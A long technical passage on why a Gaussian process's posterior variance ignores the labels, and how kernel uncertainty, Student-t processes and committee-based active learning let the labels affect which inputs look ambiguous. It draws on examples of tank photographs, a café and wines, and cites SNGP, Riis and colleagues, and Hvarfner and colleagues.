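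One of the several remedies he lists is to rescale the variogram locally so that its overall level matches the variance of the nearby labels. Multiplying the kernel and the noise by the same factor multiplies the posterior variance by that factor but leaves the weights, and therefore the estimate, unchanged. In the two-point example, the labels (5, −5) have a variance of 25, so rescaling would raise the posterior variance at 0.5 from 0.030 to 0.76, a clear improvement. But the labels (1, 1) have no variance, so the same rule would reduce the posterior variance to zero everywhere. The method also needs enough neighbours to estimate the label variance reliably, and it measures how much nearby labels vary, not whether they fit more than one rule.

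Another remedy is to work with the logarithm of the measurements, which helps when rich areas are also the most variable. On the log scale, the variance still doesn't depend on the labels. Transforming back makes the error bar proportional to the estimate. With a log-scale variance of 0.25, for example, the standard deviation is about 53 percent of the predicted grade, whether that grade is 1 gram or 100. The labels therefore affect the error in grams, but the percentage depends only on where the holes are. Goovaerts adds that exponentiating makes the results very sensitive to the choice of variogram.

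Pilger and Goovaerts both recommend conditional simulation for placing new samples. The geostatistician generates perhaps 100 random maps that all agree with the measurements, and drills where the maps differ most. If the maps come from the same Gaussian model as the kriging variance, this is no improvement on drilling where the kriging variance is highest. Matheron's rule produces such maps, and their variance at any site is the kriging variance, apart from a sampling error of about 7 percent in the standard deviation with 100 maps. Simulation from a Gaussian model is still useful for questions about many sites at once, such as whether rich ore forms a connected seam. Simulation can rank single sites differently from the kriging variance only if the maps come from a non-Gaussian model, in which the spread at a site can depend on the measured values.

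Cross-validation does use the labels. Goovaerts describes leaving out each measurement in turn, predicting it from the others and dividing the squared error by the kriging variance. If the model is sound, this ratio should average about 1. For the labels (5, −5) in the two-point example, the average is 102. The check reveals the bad kernel, which the posterior variance could not. But it tests the model only where measurements already exist, so, as Goovaerts notes, it cannot be used to choose new sites.

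### The case for tracking distance

Many machine-learning researchers want the property that geostatisticians complained about. In *Simple and Principled Uncertainty Estimation with Deterministic Deep Learning via Distance Awareness*, Liu, Lin and colleagues (2020) argue that a classifier's uncertainty ought to increase with distance from the training data. Their example is a weather chatbot, which should recognise when a user's message has nothing to do with weather. An ordinary neural network is bad at this because its confidence depends on how far an input lies from the boundary between classes. An input unlike anything in training can be far from that boundary, and the network will then be very confident in its classification.

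Liu and colleagues treat prediction as a game against nature. The training data come from one part of the input space, and outside it nature may choose any labels. The goal is to get the best score in the worst case. Suppose there are two classes and the score is the sum of squared differences between the predicted probabilities and the true answer, so lower is better. Outside the training region, a classifier that predicts 0.9 and 0.1 could score 1.62, because nature can choose the second class. Predicting 0.5 for each class guarantees a score of 0.5. The best strategy is therefore to trust the model inside the training region and give every class equal probability outside it. This strategy requires estimating how likely an input is to come from the training region, and Liu and colleagues infer that the classifier needs a good measure of distance from the training data. They call this distance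 awareness and describe it as a necessary condition for high-quality uncertainty estimates.

The part about equal probabilities is a theorem, but the step from there to distance is less secure. The paper defines distance as the average squared distance to all the training inputs. For the two clusters centred at (−2, −2) and (2, 2), that average is 17 at the centre of either cluster but only 9 at the midpoint between them, where there are no data. The paper's model case, a Gaussian process with a squared-exponential kernel, has high variance at the midpoint. Its variance is low only where an input is close to at least some training inputs.

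*A Simple Approach to Improve Single-Model Deep Uncertainty via Distance Awareness* (Liu, Padhy and colleagues, 2022) acknowledges in a footnote that the equal-probability rule, which rests on a worst-case assumption, is conservative. It grants that another prediction can be sensible when the unfamiliar input resembles a known class, as a pickup truck resembles a truck. The sine wave is a stronger case. If the function must repeat, its labels outside the data can't be arbitrary, and distance awareness would throw away that knowledge. The café trainee's two-week-old yoghurt is similar, because it should be thrown out under either of the manager's possible rules. The worst-case argument is persuasive for the chatbot, where a question about football could mean anything, but less so wherever a person has good reason to extend a rule beyond the examples. Inside the training region, the argument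 relies on the model's own prediction, so it offers no way to notice two rules that fit equally well.

Liu and colleagues turned their argument into a method called the spectral-normalized neural Gaussian process (SNGP), which changes an ordinary network in two ways. It limits the size of the weights in each layer, so that meaningfully different inputs do not get the same internal representation. It also replaces the last layer with an approximate Gaussian process, which is a linear model on about a thousand cosine functions of that representation. The variance of this layer has the same form as the linear-kernel formula above, except that each training example is weighted according to the network's prediction for it.

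SNGP worked well on the tests its designers chose. In one test, the task was to pick out photographs of house numbers after training on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs of ten kinds of object. SNGP scored 0.990 out of 1, compared with 0.964 for an ensemble of ten ordinary networks and 0.781 for a single one, and it took about a sixth of the ensemble's time per image.

SNGP has held up since. The survey *Uncertainty quantification for trustworthy deep learning* (2026) ranks it among the strongest methods that need only one network, but notes that it misses the uncertainty between distinct solutions that training might have reached. *Uncertainty-Aware Image Classification In Biomedical Imaging Using Spectral-normalized Neural Gaussian Processes* (2026) reports that networks trained on images of blood cells and of amyloid plaques were overconfident on other kinds of image, with or without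 dropout, while SNGP's confidence was suitably lower. Researchers are still extending the method. *Flexible Spectral-Normalized Neural Gaussian Process for Dynamic Aperture Prediction* (2026), for instance, extends it to predict which particles stay stable in an accelerator.

Wizgall, Tirpitz and colleagues (2026) ran the most rigorous test in *A Ground-Truth Framework for Uncertainty Disentanglement with Posterior Risk*. They took the inputs of 13 real datasets and generated new labels from known priors, so they could compute how uncertain an ideal learner should be about each input. Of the 17 methods tested, a version of SNGP was one of the two whose uncertainty came closest to the ideal ranking. The limit on the weights explains part of this result, since it also improved other methods that get their uncertainty from a single network, though it made no difference to ensembles.

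Wizgall and colleagues then trained each method on white wines, described by chemical measurements, and checked whether its uncertainty was higher for red wines. Red wines as a group lie far from white ones, so they ran a second comparison with red and white wines matched for distance from the training data. In the scores below, 0.5 is chance.

| Method | All red wines | Matched for distance |
|---|---|---|
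| Distance from the training data alone | 0.982 | 0.537 |
| Gaussian process | 0.979 | 0.566 |
| SNGP | 0.976 | 0.547 |
| Ensemble of networks | 0.968 | 0.666 |
| Classifier trained on both kinds of wine | 0.997 | 0.954 |

The matched red wines could be told apart from white ones, as the last row shows. They combined ordinary measurements in unusual ways. A Gaussian process with the kernel that generated the labels was more uncertain about them than about the matched white wines, so they were farther away by that kernel's distance, though not by the distance used for matching. The uncertainty of SNGP and of the Gaussian process with a fitted kernel barely separated the two groups. The ensemble did better because its members disagreed more about the red wines, but its uncertainty ranked a red wine above a matched white one only about two times in three.

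## Whether the variance measures disagreement between concepts

Disagreement, which helped the ensemble with the matched wines, is also what the researchers in the tank story needed to detect. A short argument suggests that the posterior variance of a Gaussian process with a fixed kernel cannot detect it:

1. The posterior variance does not depend on the labels.
2. Whether the data leave a concept undecided does depend on the labels.
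3. So the posterior variance does not measure concept ambiguity.

The algebra of Gaussian conditioning establishes the first premise, and the café example makes the second plausible. Suppose the fridge holds milk from two dairies, each of which supplied half of the old cartons and half of the fresh ones. If the manager throws out all the old cartons, the carton that has been open for four days is ambiguous, as before. If the manager instead throws out one dairy's milk, old and fresh alike, that carton is not ambiguous. The cartons are the same in both cases and only the labels differ, so the posterior variance is the same even though the ambiguity differs.

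### The variance as disagreement between draws

There is a serious objection to this argument. Draw two functions independently from the posterior and call their values at a new input F and F′. Each has mean m and variance v, so the difference F − F′ has mean zero and variance 2v. Therefore

v = ½ E[(F − F′)²]

The posterior variance is half the average squared difference between two functions drawn independently from the posterior. Those functions are the learner's candidate explanations of the data, so the variance seems to measure disagreement between them. D'Angelo and Henning describe the posterior standard deviation as model disagreement, and treat the spread of outputs across sampled networks as its counterpart for neural networks.

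The identity holds for any distribution with a finite variance. Together with the first premise, it implies that the average disagreement between posterior draws is the same for every set of labels. So anyone who accepts the variance as a measure of ambiguity has to reject the second premise, and they would be right to reject it for the functions that are possible under a Gaussian process.

### Why changing the labels leaves the disagreement unchanged

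Take exact measurements first, and a hypothesis class that is closed under addition and subtraction, so that the sum and the difference of any two functions in the class are also in it. Suppose f₀ and f both fit the labels. Their difference f − f₀ is in the class and equals zero at every training input. Conversely, adding any function in the class that vanishes on the training inputs to f₀ gives another function that fits. So

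functions that fit = f₀ + (functions in the class that vanish on the training inputs)

The labels determine f₀. They have no effect on which functions vanish on the training inputs, and those functions account for all the disagreement.

Straight lines are the simplest example of this. If someone measures the height of a line at x = 0, the lines that fit form a fan through the measured point. A different measured height moves the whole fan up or down without changing how far apart its lines are at x = 2. Mathematicians who study how well measurements can determine a function use the general version of this fact. *On the power of adaption and randomization 2* (2026), for example, notes that the inputs consistent with a set of measurements form an affine subspace, which is a flat set like a line or a plane that need not pass through zero. Different measured values give parallel sets. In the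 probabilistic counterpart, Matheron's rule, changing the labels moves every posterior draw by the same function.

This explains why the labels drop out, but it doesn't yet give a useful measure of disagreement. If a function is 0 at every training input and 1 at the new input, multiplying it by 1,000 leaves it at 0 on the training inputs but raises it to 1,000 at the new one. So when the class puts no limit on the size of its functions, the ones that fit the data either all agree at an input or disagree there without bound. A Gaussian prior avoids this by making large functions improbable, and a cap on their size avoids it without using probability.

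### A cap on the size of the function

Every kernel defines a measure of a function's size, called the *norm*. For a function that is a weighted sum of kernels, f(x) = Σᵢ αᵢ k(x, zᵢ), the squared norm is Σᵢⱼ αᵢαⱼ k(zᵢ, zⱼ). With the linear kernel, the norm is the length of the weight vector. With the squared-exponential kernel, any function that takes large values or changes quickly has a large norm.

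Many functions pass exactly through labels y at the training inputs. The one with the smallest norm is the posterior mean m, and its squared norm is yᵀK⁻¹y. Now require the function to take the value t at a new input x as well. Maddalena, Scharnhorst and Jones (2020), in *Deterministic error bounds for kernel-based learning techniques under bounded noise*, show that the smallest squared norm becomes

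yᵀK⁻¹y + (t − m(x))² / s²(x)

where s²(x) is the posterior variance. With one training input, this is the completed square from the derivation of the posterior. A function of norm at most B can therefore reach the value t only if this sum is at most B². Solving for t gives the range of values at x among all functions of norm at most B that fit the data:

m(x) ± √(B² − yᵀK⁻¹y) · s(x)

Lahr, Köhler and colleagues (2025), in *Optimal kernel regression bounds under energy-bounded noise*, trace this result to Weinberger and Golomb (1959). The labels affect the width of the range only through the square root, which does not contain x, so they multiply the disagreement by the same factor at every x.

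The earlier example of the two analysts shows the effect with exact measurements at 0 and 1, a squared-exponential kernel, and B = 12.

| | Labels (1, 1) | Labels (5, −5) |
|---|---|---|
| Smallest norm that fits | 1.12 | 11.27 |
| Factor multiplying s(x) | 11.95 | 4.11 |
| Range at x = 0.5 | 1.10 ± 2.09 | 0 ± 0.72 |
| Range at x = 3 | 0.09 ± 11.79 | −1.58 ± 4.06 |

The labels (5, −5) make the range 2.9 times narrower at both inputs, and would do the same at any other input. A system that queries the input with the widest range would therefore choose the same input under either set of labels.

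A drop in the labels from 5 to −5 also narrows the range of possible values, because a function must use up most of its permitted norm to pass through both. This is unhelpful, since a person who saw that drop would become less sure of the values nearby. Maddalena and colleagues prove that a new measurement consistent with the norm limit can never widen the range anywhere. It becomes clear that something was wrong with the assumptions only when the labels are so extreme that no function within the norm limit B fits them.

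By the same logic, labels that are all zero leave a function the most room to vary elsewhere, since fitting them uses up none of the allowed norm. Krieg and Ullrich (2026), in *Approximation of Functions*, call such data the least informative. For linear problems of this kind, *Algorithms and Complexity for some Multivariate Problems* (2019) concludes that the all-zero data almost determine the worst-case error, and that there is no need to choose measurements in response to earlier answers. The engineer who schedules all the temperature sensors in advance therefore also gives up at most a small constant factor in worst-case error.

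For noisy data, Lahr and colleagues cap the total squared noise as well as the norm of the function. If they merge the two caps into one by fixing a noise level σ, the range has the same form as before, with a single factor that depends on the labels. Under separate caps, the exact range requires the best σ for each input, with different values for the upper and lower ends, so the labels can alter the disagreement by different amounts at different inputs. The single factor is therefore exact for noise-free data, and for noisy data only under the merged cap.

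### Classes where the labels matter

Suppose we know only that a function never changes faster than its input, so |f(x) − f(z)| ≤ |x − z|. Krieg and Ullrich use this class of Lipschitz functions as their introductory example. The class is not closed under addition, because the sum of two functions with slope 1 has slope 2. After a measurement yᵢ at xᵢ, f(x) must lie within |x − xᵢ| of yᵢ, so the possible values at x run from the largest yᵢ − |x − xᵢ| to the smallest yᵢ + |x − xᵢ|.

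This example again uses exact measurements at 0 and 1. If both labels are 0, the function can take any value from −0.5 to 0.5 at x = 0.5. If the labels are 0 and 1, the function has to climb at the maximum allowed slope between them, so its value at x = 0.5 is 0.5. At x = 3, the possible values run from −2 to 2 in the first case and from −1 to 3 in the second, a width of 4 in both. Changing one label therefore reduces the width from 1 to 0 at x = 0.5 but leaves it unchanged at x = 3, so multiplying every width by the same factor could not produce this change.

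D'Angelo and Henning describe a more extreme class, with only two hypotheses, to show that Bayesian uncertainty need not detect unfamiliar inputs. The hypotheses, g and h, give different values at every input, so one exact observation shows which is true. No doubt then remains at any input, however far from the observation. If the labels are noisy, it takes more data to reach the same confidence, but distance still has no effect.

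In this class, either label removes all doubt about which hypothesis is correct. If we add a third hypothesis that agrees with g at the observed input but differs from it elsewhere, the remaining doubt depends on the label. A label that matches h still determines the function everywhere, but a label that matches g leaves two hypotheses that disagree about other inputs.

In the talk that MIRI published, Taylor describes a learner that keeps a set of models that have done well so far and treats an input as ambiguous if those models disagree about it by more than a set tolerance. Taylor reports that this type of learner can succeed when the class is a small finite set or a low-dimensional linear one. When the class is linear, the labels don't affect which inputs are ambiguous, because the class is closed under addition. A finite set of two or more concepts is not closed under addition, so the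 labels can determine whether an input is ambiguous.

### Three features and four photographs

Suppose the army researchers describe each photograph by three features, each equal to 1 or −1. Feature s is 1 if the tank is Soviet-made, b is 1 if the picture is bright, and c is 1 if it is a close-up. A colleague labels four photographs without explaining what the labels mean. Here are two sets of labels the colleague might give.

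| Photograph | s | b | c | Labels that follow c | Labels that follow s |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Soviet, bright, close-up | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Soviet, bright, distant | 1 | 1 | −1 | −1 | 1 |
| American, dark, close-up | −1 | −1 | 1 | 1 | −1 |
| American, dark, distant | −1 | −1 | −1 | −1 | −1 |

Since s and b are equal in all four photographs, labels that follow s also follow b. The new photograph is a close-up of a Soviet tank under cloud, (1, −1, 1). If the labels follow c, its label should be 1, and there is no need to ask the colleague which concept they meant. If the labels follow s, the colleague may have meant either the make of tank or the brightness, which give the new photograph opposite labels.

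In the first case, a Gaussian process has a linear kernel over all three features, a prior variance of 1 for each weight, and a noise variance of 0.1. The new photograph's feature vector has components along two perpendicular directions. Along c, its squared component is 1 and the training photographs' squared components sum to 4, so this direction adds 1/(1 + 4/0.1), or about 0.024, to the posterior variance. Along the direction in which s and b differ, its squared component is 2 and the training photographs have no component, so this direction adds the full 2. The posterior variance is about 2.02, whatever the labels are.

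Now suppose the researchers believe that the colleague used exactly one feature. The three possible concepts are then f = w·s, f = w·b and f = w·c, which start with equal probability. In each, the weight w has a Gaussian prior with variance 1. Under any one concept, the model is a Gaussian process with a fixed kernel, and the four photographs reduce the variance of w to 1/41, or 0.024. The variance of f at the new photograph is also 0.024, because each feature there is 1 or −1.

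Combining the concepts requires the *law of total variance*. Let pⱼ be the posterior probability of concept j, let μⱼ and vⱼ be its mean and variance at the new input, and let μ̄ = Σⱼ pⱼμⱼ be the overall mean. Write the error of the overall mean in two parts:

f∗ − μ̄ = (f∗ − μⱼ) + (μⱼ − μ̄)

If concept j is correct, the first part averages zero and the second is a constant. Squaring and averaging therefore gives vⱼ + (μⱼ − μ̄)², with no cross term. Averaging again over the concepts gives

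total variance = Σⱼ pⱼvⱼ + Σⱼ pⱼ(μⱼ − μ̄)²

The first sum is the *within-concept variance*, the average uncertainty that would remain if the concept were known. The second is the *between-concept variance*, which measures how far apart the concepts' predictions are. *An ensemble-based approach for multi-fidelity emulation and adaptive sampling* (Mohammadi, 2026) averages Gaussian processes with different kernels and calls the second term "structural disagreement (or ambiguity)". Each vⱼ does not depend on the labels, unlike the means μⱼ and the probabilities pⱼ.

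By Bayes' rule, each concept's probability is proportional to how probable it makes the observed labels. If the labels follow c, "close-up" reproduces them with a weight near 1. The best weight for "Soviet-made" is zero, because half the Soviet tanks are labelled 1 and half −1. All four labels would then have to be noise of size 1, and the typical size is 0.3. The labels are therefore about 300 million times more probable under "close-up" than under "Soviet-made". If the labels follow s, "Soviet-made" and "bright" fit them equally well, so each has probability one half. For the new photograph, however, "Soviet-made" predicts 0.98 and "bright" predicts −0.98.

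| | Labels follow c | Labels follow s |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed kernel on all three features | 2.02 | 2.02 |
| One-feature concepts: within | 0.024 | 0.024 |
| One-feature concepts: between | less than 0.00000001 | 0.95 |
| One-feature concepts: total | 0.024 | 0.98 |
| Fixed kernel on s alone | 0.024 | 0.024 |

Suppose the system asks the colleague whenever the variance exceeds 0.5. With the three-feature kernel, it asks in both cases, and the question is a false alarm when the labels follow c. The learner with one-feature concepts asks only when the labels follow s. A system whose kernel contains only s never asks. When the labels follow s, it confidently predicts 0.98 and ignores brightness. When they follow c, it predicts 0 with the same confidence, although the right answer is 1.

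The new photograph is equally far from the training photographs in every column of the table, so no measure of novelty could distinguish the two cases.

The between-concept variance can be near zero even when the data have not settled the concept. Dustin and Clarke (2024) point out in *A Conservation Law for Posterior Predictive Variance* that the term is zero when one model has all the probability or when the remaining models make the same prediction. If the labels follow s and the new photograph shows a Soviet tank in sunshine, "Soviet-made" and "bright" are still tied, but both predict 0.98, so the system has no reason to ask anyone about that photograph.

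### Is the three-feature process just more open-minded?

A defender of the three-feature Gaussian process could reply that it is not mistaken, because it allows the labels to depend on any weighted sum of the features. When the labels follow c, the rules "c + s − b" and "c − s + b" fit them as well as c does, because s − b is zero in every training photograph. For the new photograph, these rules give 3 and −1, while c alone gives 1. Someone who considers such rules plausible should be unsure of the new label, and a variance of 2.02 correctly represents that uncertainty.

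This reply is right about the probability. The process computes the correct posterior variance for its prior, and the alarm is false only for someone who believes that the colleague used a single feature. The wider prior can also help. Suppose the colleague meant "Soviet-made and close-up", so that only the first photograph has the label 1. No single feature matches those labels. The one-feature learner gives its three concepts equal probabilities, with a prediction of 0.16 and a variance of 0.24, so it would not ask, although the right answer is 1, whereas the three-feature process would ask. Taylor raises this problem in the MIRI talk, where the guarantee for the learner depends on the true model being in its hypothesis set.

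But width alone does not explain the difference between the two learners. Before any labels arrive, the one-feature learner's beliefs have mean zero and covariance (x·x′)/3, because each feature has a one-in-three chance of being the one that matters. A Gaussian process has the same mean and covariance if each of its three weights has a prior variance of 1/3. Its posterior variance at the new photograph is 0.69 for any labels, so the variance is the same whether the labels follow c or s.

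The difference comes from the shape of the prior. Under the one-feature prior, the three weights have zero covariance but are not independent, because only one of them can be nonzero. Evidence that c matters is therefore also evidence that brightness does not. Under a Gaussian prior, weights with zero covariance are independent, so learning that c has a weight near 1 does not change what we believe about the weight of brightness.

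The figure of 0.69 is close to the one-feature learner's posterior variance averaged over all the labels that might arrive. There is a two-in-three chance that the labels follow s or b, which leaves an average variance of about 1, and a one-in-three chance that they follow c, which usually leaves about 0.024. The overall average is between 0.67 and 0.69. The matched Gaussian process's variance is therefore roughly right on average, but it is far too high for labels that follow c and too low for labels that follow s.

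Relabelling part of the Gaussian process's variance as "between concepts" does not help either. Under Dustin and Clarke's conservation law, the total is fixed once the model and data are fixed, but the law of total variance can divide it in many ways, depending on which unknown quantity one imagines learning. In the original three-feature process, learning all three weights would leave nothing uncertain, so the whole 2.02 counts as "between". If one learned only the weight of brightness, 1.98 would count as "between" and 0.05 as "within".

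That weight corresponds to L, the variable for how much light levels matter, which Taylor and colleagues hoped a Bayesian learner would have. The three-feature process has this weight and the photographs leave it undetermined, so the process is uncertain about the Soviet tank under cloud, as they wanted. But it is exactly as uncertain when the labels follow c and nothing suggests that light matters, because the prior cannot connect this weight to the others.

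The three-step argument holds if the person might have meant any function the kernel allows, because the labels then do not affect the ambiguity and the variance measures it. It fails if the person had one of a few distinct rules in mind, as in the tank story and the café, because the ambiguity then depends on the labels and the variance does not measure it.

### When low variance guarantees agreement

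A low variance can still rule out some disagreements. If a function has norm at most B and fits exact labels, it differs from the posterior mean at x by at most B · s(x). *Gaussian Processes and Reproducing Kernel Hilbert Spaces* (2025) derives this standard result by showing that the posterior standard deviation s(x) is the largest error the posterior mean can make at x on any function of norm 1. Two concepts that satisfy these conditions therefore differ at x by at most 2B · s(x), so they must agree for practical purposes if the variance is low enough.

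In the photograph example with exact labels, the three-feature kernel gives zero variance to any picture in which s equals b. Every weighted sum of the features that fits the four labels gives the same answer for such a picture, so the system can skip the picture without knowing which sum the colleague had in mind.

The guarantee covers only concepts that the kernel can represent. The kernel that uses s alone gives low variance for the Soviet tank under cloud, but "bright" is not a function of s, so the bound does not apply to it. The guarantee also needs a value for B, which the data alone cannot supply. *Reliable sampling-based RKHS norm estimation via superconvergence* (2026) explains that the norm of the fitted function is always a lower bound on the norm of the true one, while the guarantee requires an upper bound. Lahr and colleagues list a wrong kernel and an unknown norm limit among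 the main limitations of their bounds, and say that practitioners usually handle both by tuning and estimating from data.

Many rules that people use have no finite norm under the squared-exponential kernel, because every function with a finite norm under that kernel is continuous, and a rule such as "throw it out after three days" jumps from one answer to the other. With a length scale of 1 and exact labels of −1 at x = 0 and 1 at x = 1, a rule that switches from −1 to 1 at x = 0.4 fits the labels, and so does a rule that switches at x = 0.6. At x = 0.5, the first rule gives 1 and the second gives −1. The posterior variance there has fallen to 3 percent of its prior value and the standard deviation is 0.17, so the two rules' answers differ by more than eleven standard deviations.

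## How uncertainty about the kernel lets the labels back in

The posterior variance is independent of the labels only when the kernel is fixed, and people seldom know the right kernel in advance. If only the kernel's overall scale is unknown, the labels stretch or shrink all the error bars together. If the relevant features are also unknown, the labels can change which inputs look uncertain, which a system needs in order to detect ambiguity between concepts.

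### An unknown overall scale

In *Student-t Processes as Alternatives to Gaussian Processes*, Shah, Wilson and Ghahramani (2014) call it "somewhat disappointing" that a Gaussian process's variance doesn't depend on the labels. In their alternative, the function's values at any finite set of inputs follow a joint Student-t distribution, which is bell-shaped like the Gaussian but makes extreme values more likely. A parameter ν, which must exceed 2, controls how much more likely they are, and the process approaches a Gaussian process as ν grows.

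With the same kernel, the posterior mean is the same as before. The posterior variance is the Gaussian process variance multiplied by

(ν + yᵀK⁻¹y − 2) / (ν + n − 2)

Here n is the number of labels, and K includes any noise. The quantity yᵀK⁻¹y measures how large and uneven the labels are relative to what the kernel predicts. If the kernel is right, yᵀK⁻¹y averages n, so the factor is close to 1. Tracey and Wolpert (2018), in *Upgrading from Gaussian Processes to Student's-T Processes*, recommend the method for aircraft design, where a smooth function can drop suddenly, such as when a wing stalls.

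With ν = 5, the two analysts who measured at 0 and 1 would now get different variances:

| | Labels (1, 1) | Labels (5, −5) |
|---|---|---|
| yᵀK⁻¹y | 1.24 | 127 |
| Factor | 0.85 | 26 |
| Variance at x = 0.5 | 0.026 | 0.79 |
| Variance at x = 3 | 0.83 | 25 |

This is much closer to how a person would react to a fall from 5 to −5. Under a cap on the function's norm, by contrast, such labels narrow the range.

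But the variance at 3 is still 32 times the variance at 0.5, whichever labels arrived. The labels multiply every variance by the same factor, so a learner that queries the most uncertain input makes the same choice as before. The factor is the same everywhere because, as Shah and colleagues show, the Student-t process is equivalent to a Gaussian process whose kernel has one unknown multiplier. The factor in the formula is the posterior mean of that multiplier. They had first derived the process from a prior over the entire kernel, which seems much more flexible, and were surprised that it gives the same predictions as a prior over a single number.

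The labels change every variance by the same factor only if the noise scales with the kernel. Shah and colleagues keep the formulas exact by scaling the noise this way. If the noise level were known separately, a larger kernel multiplier would also reduce smoothing, and the labels could change some variances more than others.

A threshold on the variance does respond to a common factor, but not necessarily in a useful way. In the four tank photographs, make and brightness always coincide, while distance varies separately. For the new close-up of a Soviet tank under cloud, the three-feature kernel with ν = 5 gives a variance of 1.15 if the labels follow distance and 1.01 if they follow make. The variance is slightly higher when the labels follow distance, even though that case isn't ambiguous. Two of the three features rise and fall together in these photographs, so the prior allows more variation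 in that direction, and labels that follow distance are a little less probable under it.

The Student-t process is still a better regression model in many cases. On all five of Shah and colleagues' regression datasets, it gave the held-out labels a higher probability than a Gaussian process did, but its squared error was lower on only three. Those results concern the width of the error bars, which a single scale factor can correct.

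### Fitting the kernel to the labels

The usual way to set a kernel is to choose the settings under which the observed labels are most probable. That probability, with the unknown function averaged out, is the *marginal likelihood*. Its logarithm is

−½ yᵀ(K + σ²I)⁻¹y − ½ log |K + σ²I| − (n/2) log 2π

The first term of the log marginal likelihood penalises a kernel when the labels vary more than is probable under it. The second term penalises flexibility, because it contains a determinant that is large when the kernel could have produced many different sets of labels. The labels appear only in the first term, but the kernel settings that maximise the sum depend on them, and so does any variance computed from those settings.

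The effect is drastic with very little data. If the two analysts fit only the length scale, the labels (1, 1) push it towards infinity, and the fitted function becomes a constant with zero variance everywhere. The labels (5, −5) push the length scale towards zero, and the variance returns to its prior level everywhere except at the two measured points.

Fitting becomes more interesting when each feature has its own setting. A squared-exponential kernel can have a separate length scale ℓ for each feature d:

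k(x, x′) = exp(−½ Σ_d (x_d − x′_d)² / ℓ_d²)

A feature with a very long length scale hardly affects the distance between two inputs. Fitting the length scales therefore determines how much each feature counts, which researchers call *automatic relevance determination*. In a linear kernel, the prior variance of each feature's weight controls this instead, and a feature whose weight has zero variance has no effect on the kernel.

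For the tank photographs, this gives the right result when the labels follow distance. With a noise variance of 0.1, the marginal likelihood is highest when make and brightness have zero relevance and distance has a prior variance of 0.975. The variance at the new photograph falls from 2.02 to 0.024, so the system no longer raises a false alarm.

If the labels follow make, the fit removes distance and assigns a total of 0.975 to make and brightness. The photographs don't determine how to divide this total, because every division has the same marginal likelihood. The model predicts 0.98 for the new photograph if all of it goes to make and −0.98 if all of it goes to brightness, with a variance of 0.024 in both cases. An even split gives a prediction of 0 with a variance of 0.98. The split depends on where the optimiser starts, so whether the system requests help depends on that too.

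Real data would rarely produce an exact tie, but a near tie causes the same problem if the system keeps only the better kernel. Suppose brightness is measured as 1 and 0.9 in the two bright pictures and −1 and −0.9 in the two dark ones, and all the labels are still 1 or −1. One kernel uses only make and the other uses only brightness, each with a prior variance of 1. The marginal likelihood favours make by 51 to 49. A system that selects the make kernel gets a variance of 0.024 and doesn't ask, while one that keeps both kernels gets a variance of about 1.

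Current methods for choosing a kernel often keep only the best one. *The Kernel Manifold* (2026) describes using the marginal likelihood to search many kernel forms for one optimised kernel. *Automated Kernel Discovery Towards Understanding High-dimensional Bayesian Optimization* (2026) picks one kernel in each round by how well it predicts each label from the others. Keeping one kernel is reasonable when it is far more probable than the rest. But *Uncertainty quantification in mechanics* (2026) warns that the posterior over a kernel's settings is often not sharply peaked and may have several peaks.

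### Several settings at once

Riis and colleagues begin with an example in which the posterior over length scale and noise has two peaks. At one peak, a long length scale and a lot of noise give a smooth curve that misses most of the scattered data points. At the other, a short length scale and little noise give a wiggly curve that follows the same points closely. Both fits are plausible, but they lead to different choices of what to measure next. Riis and colleagues argue that a two-peaked posterior like this is likely with small datasets.

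Their remedy is to keep both. They put a prior on the length scales and the noise, and draw about 1,500 settings from the posterior by Markov chain Monte Carlo, a simulation method that visits settings in proportion to their probability. Each setting gives a Gaussian process with its own mean and variance at every candidate input. Riis and colleagues build two scores from these:

- B-QBC (Bayesian query-by-committee) is the variance of the means across settings. In the language of the law of total variance, it is the part between kernels.
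- QB-MGP (query by mixture of Gaussian processes) adds the average variance within each setting, which gives the total.

The labels affect both scores.

Riis and colleagues tested the scores on six simulators, all standard mathematical functions of one to six variables with added noise. Each run started with three measurements and added one at a time where the score was highest. They repeated every experiment ten times from different starting points. The baseline score was the ordinary predictive variance. They also tried the average within-setting variance alone, and BALD applied to the kernel's settings, which measures how much a label should reveal about the length scales and noise rather than about the function.

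The table gives the average improvement over the baseline across the six simulators. Negative numbers mean that the score did worse.

| Score | Marginal likelihood | Prediction error |
|---|---|---|
| Average variance within settings | 16% | 5% |
| BALD on the settings | −8% | −49% |
| B-QBC | 41% | 9% |
| QB-MGP | 29% | 12% |

These percentages compare areas under learning curves, so they summarise the whole run rather than its end. For the marginal likelihood, Riis and colleagues measured the area between each curve and the best value any method reached. The 41 percent therefore means that the runs stayed closer to that value, not that the labels became 41 percent more probable. The percentages are also averages over six simulators. B-QBC improved the marginal likelihood on all six, by between 24 and 76 percent, but its prediction error was worse than the baseline's on two.

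This pattern makes sense because querying where the settings disagree is a good way to find out which one is right, and that improves the marginal likelihood. Predicting well everywhere also requires measurements where predictions are equally uncertain under every setting, which is where the within-setting variance is high. Queries where the settings disagree are more useful to a system for working out what a person meant.

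A seventh simulator, which Riis and colleagues built from measurements of a motorcycle accident, exposed a weakness in B-QBC. The noise in these measurements is almost thirty times larger at some inputs than at others, but the model assumed the same noise everywhere. In the middle of the range, one group of settings treated the scatter as noise and another treated it as rapid movement of the function, so B-QBC kept querying there. Both explanations were wrong, because no setting allowed the noise to vary. QB-MGP did well because its variance term made it query elsewhere too. After 40 queries both methods had covered the range similarly, but B-QBC had made many of its first 20 queries in the middle.

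### Kernels that agree on the answer but not on its error

B-QBC compares only the means. Hvarfner, Hutter and colleagues (2023), in *Self-Correcting Bayesian Optimization through Bayesian Active Learning*, object that this ignores much of the difference between settings, such as the overall scale of the function. The Student-t process is the extreme case because every possible scale gives the same mean. B-QBC would therefore be zero at every input, even if some scales implied error bars ten times wider than others.

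Hvarfner and colleagues' method, SAL (statistical distance-based active learning), compares whole predictive distributions. It measures the distance between each sampled setting's prediction and the combined prediction, then averages over the settings. Using the squared difference between means as the distance gives B-QBC, and using the Kullback–Leibler divergence gives BALD. They recommend the Hellinger distance, which depends on how much two distributions overlap. In one of their illustrations, this distance leads the learner to measure the same input twice, because the settings give different estimates of how noisy the first reading was.

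Hvarfner and colleagues reran the six functions with 25 repetitions each and scored the methods by the probability they gave to held-out labels. SAL with the Hellinger distance ranked first overall, followed by B-QBC and BALD, but it did less well on prediction error. On one function, only SAL and BALD gave stable results. Riis and colleagues had concluded that BALD might not suit Gaussian process regression at all, which now looks too strong. However, the two experiments measured success differently, and Riis and colleagues had fixed the overall scale at 1, while Hvarfner and colleagues treated it as unknown.

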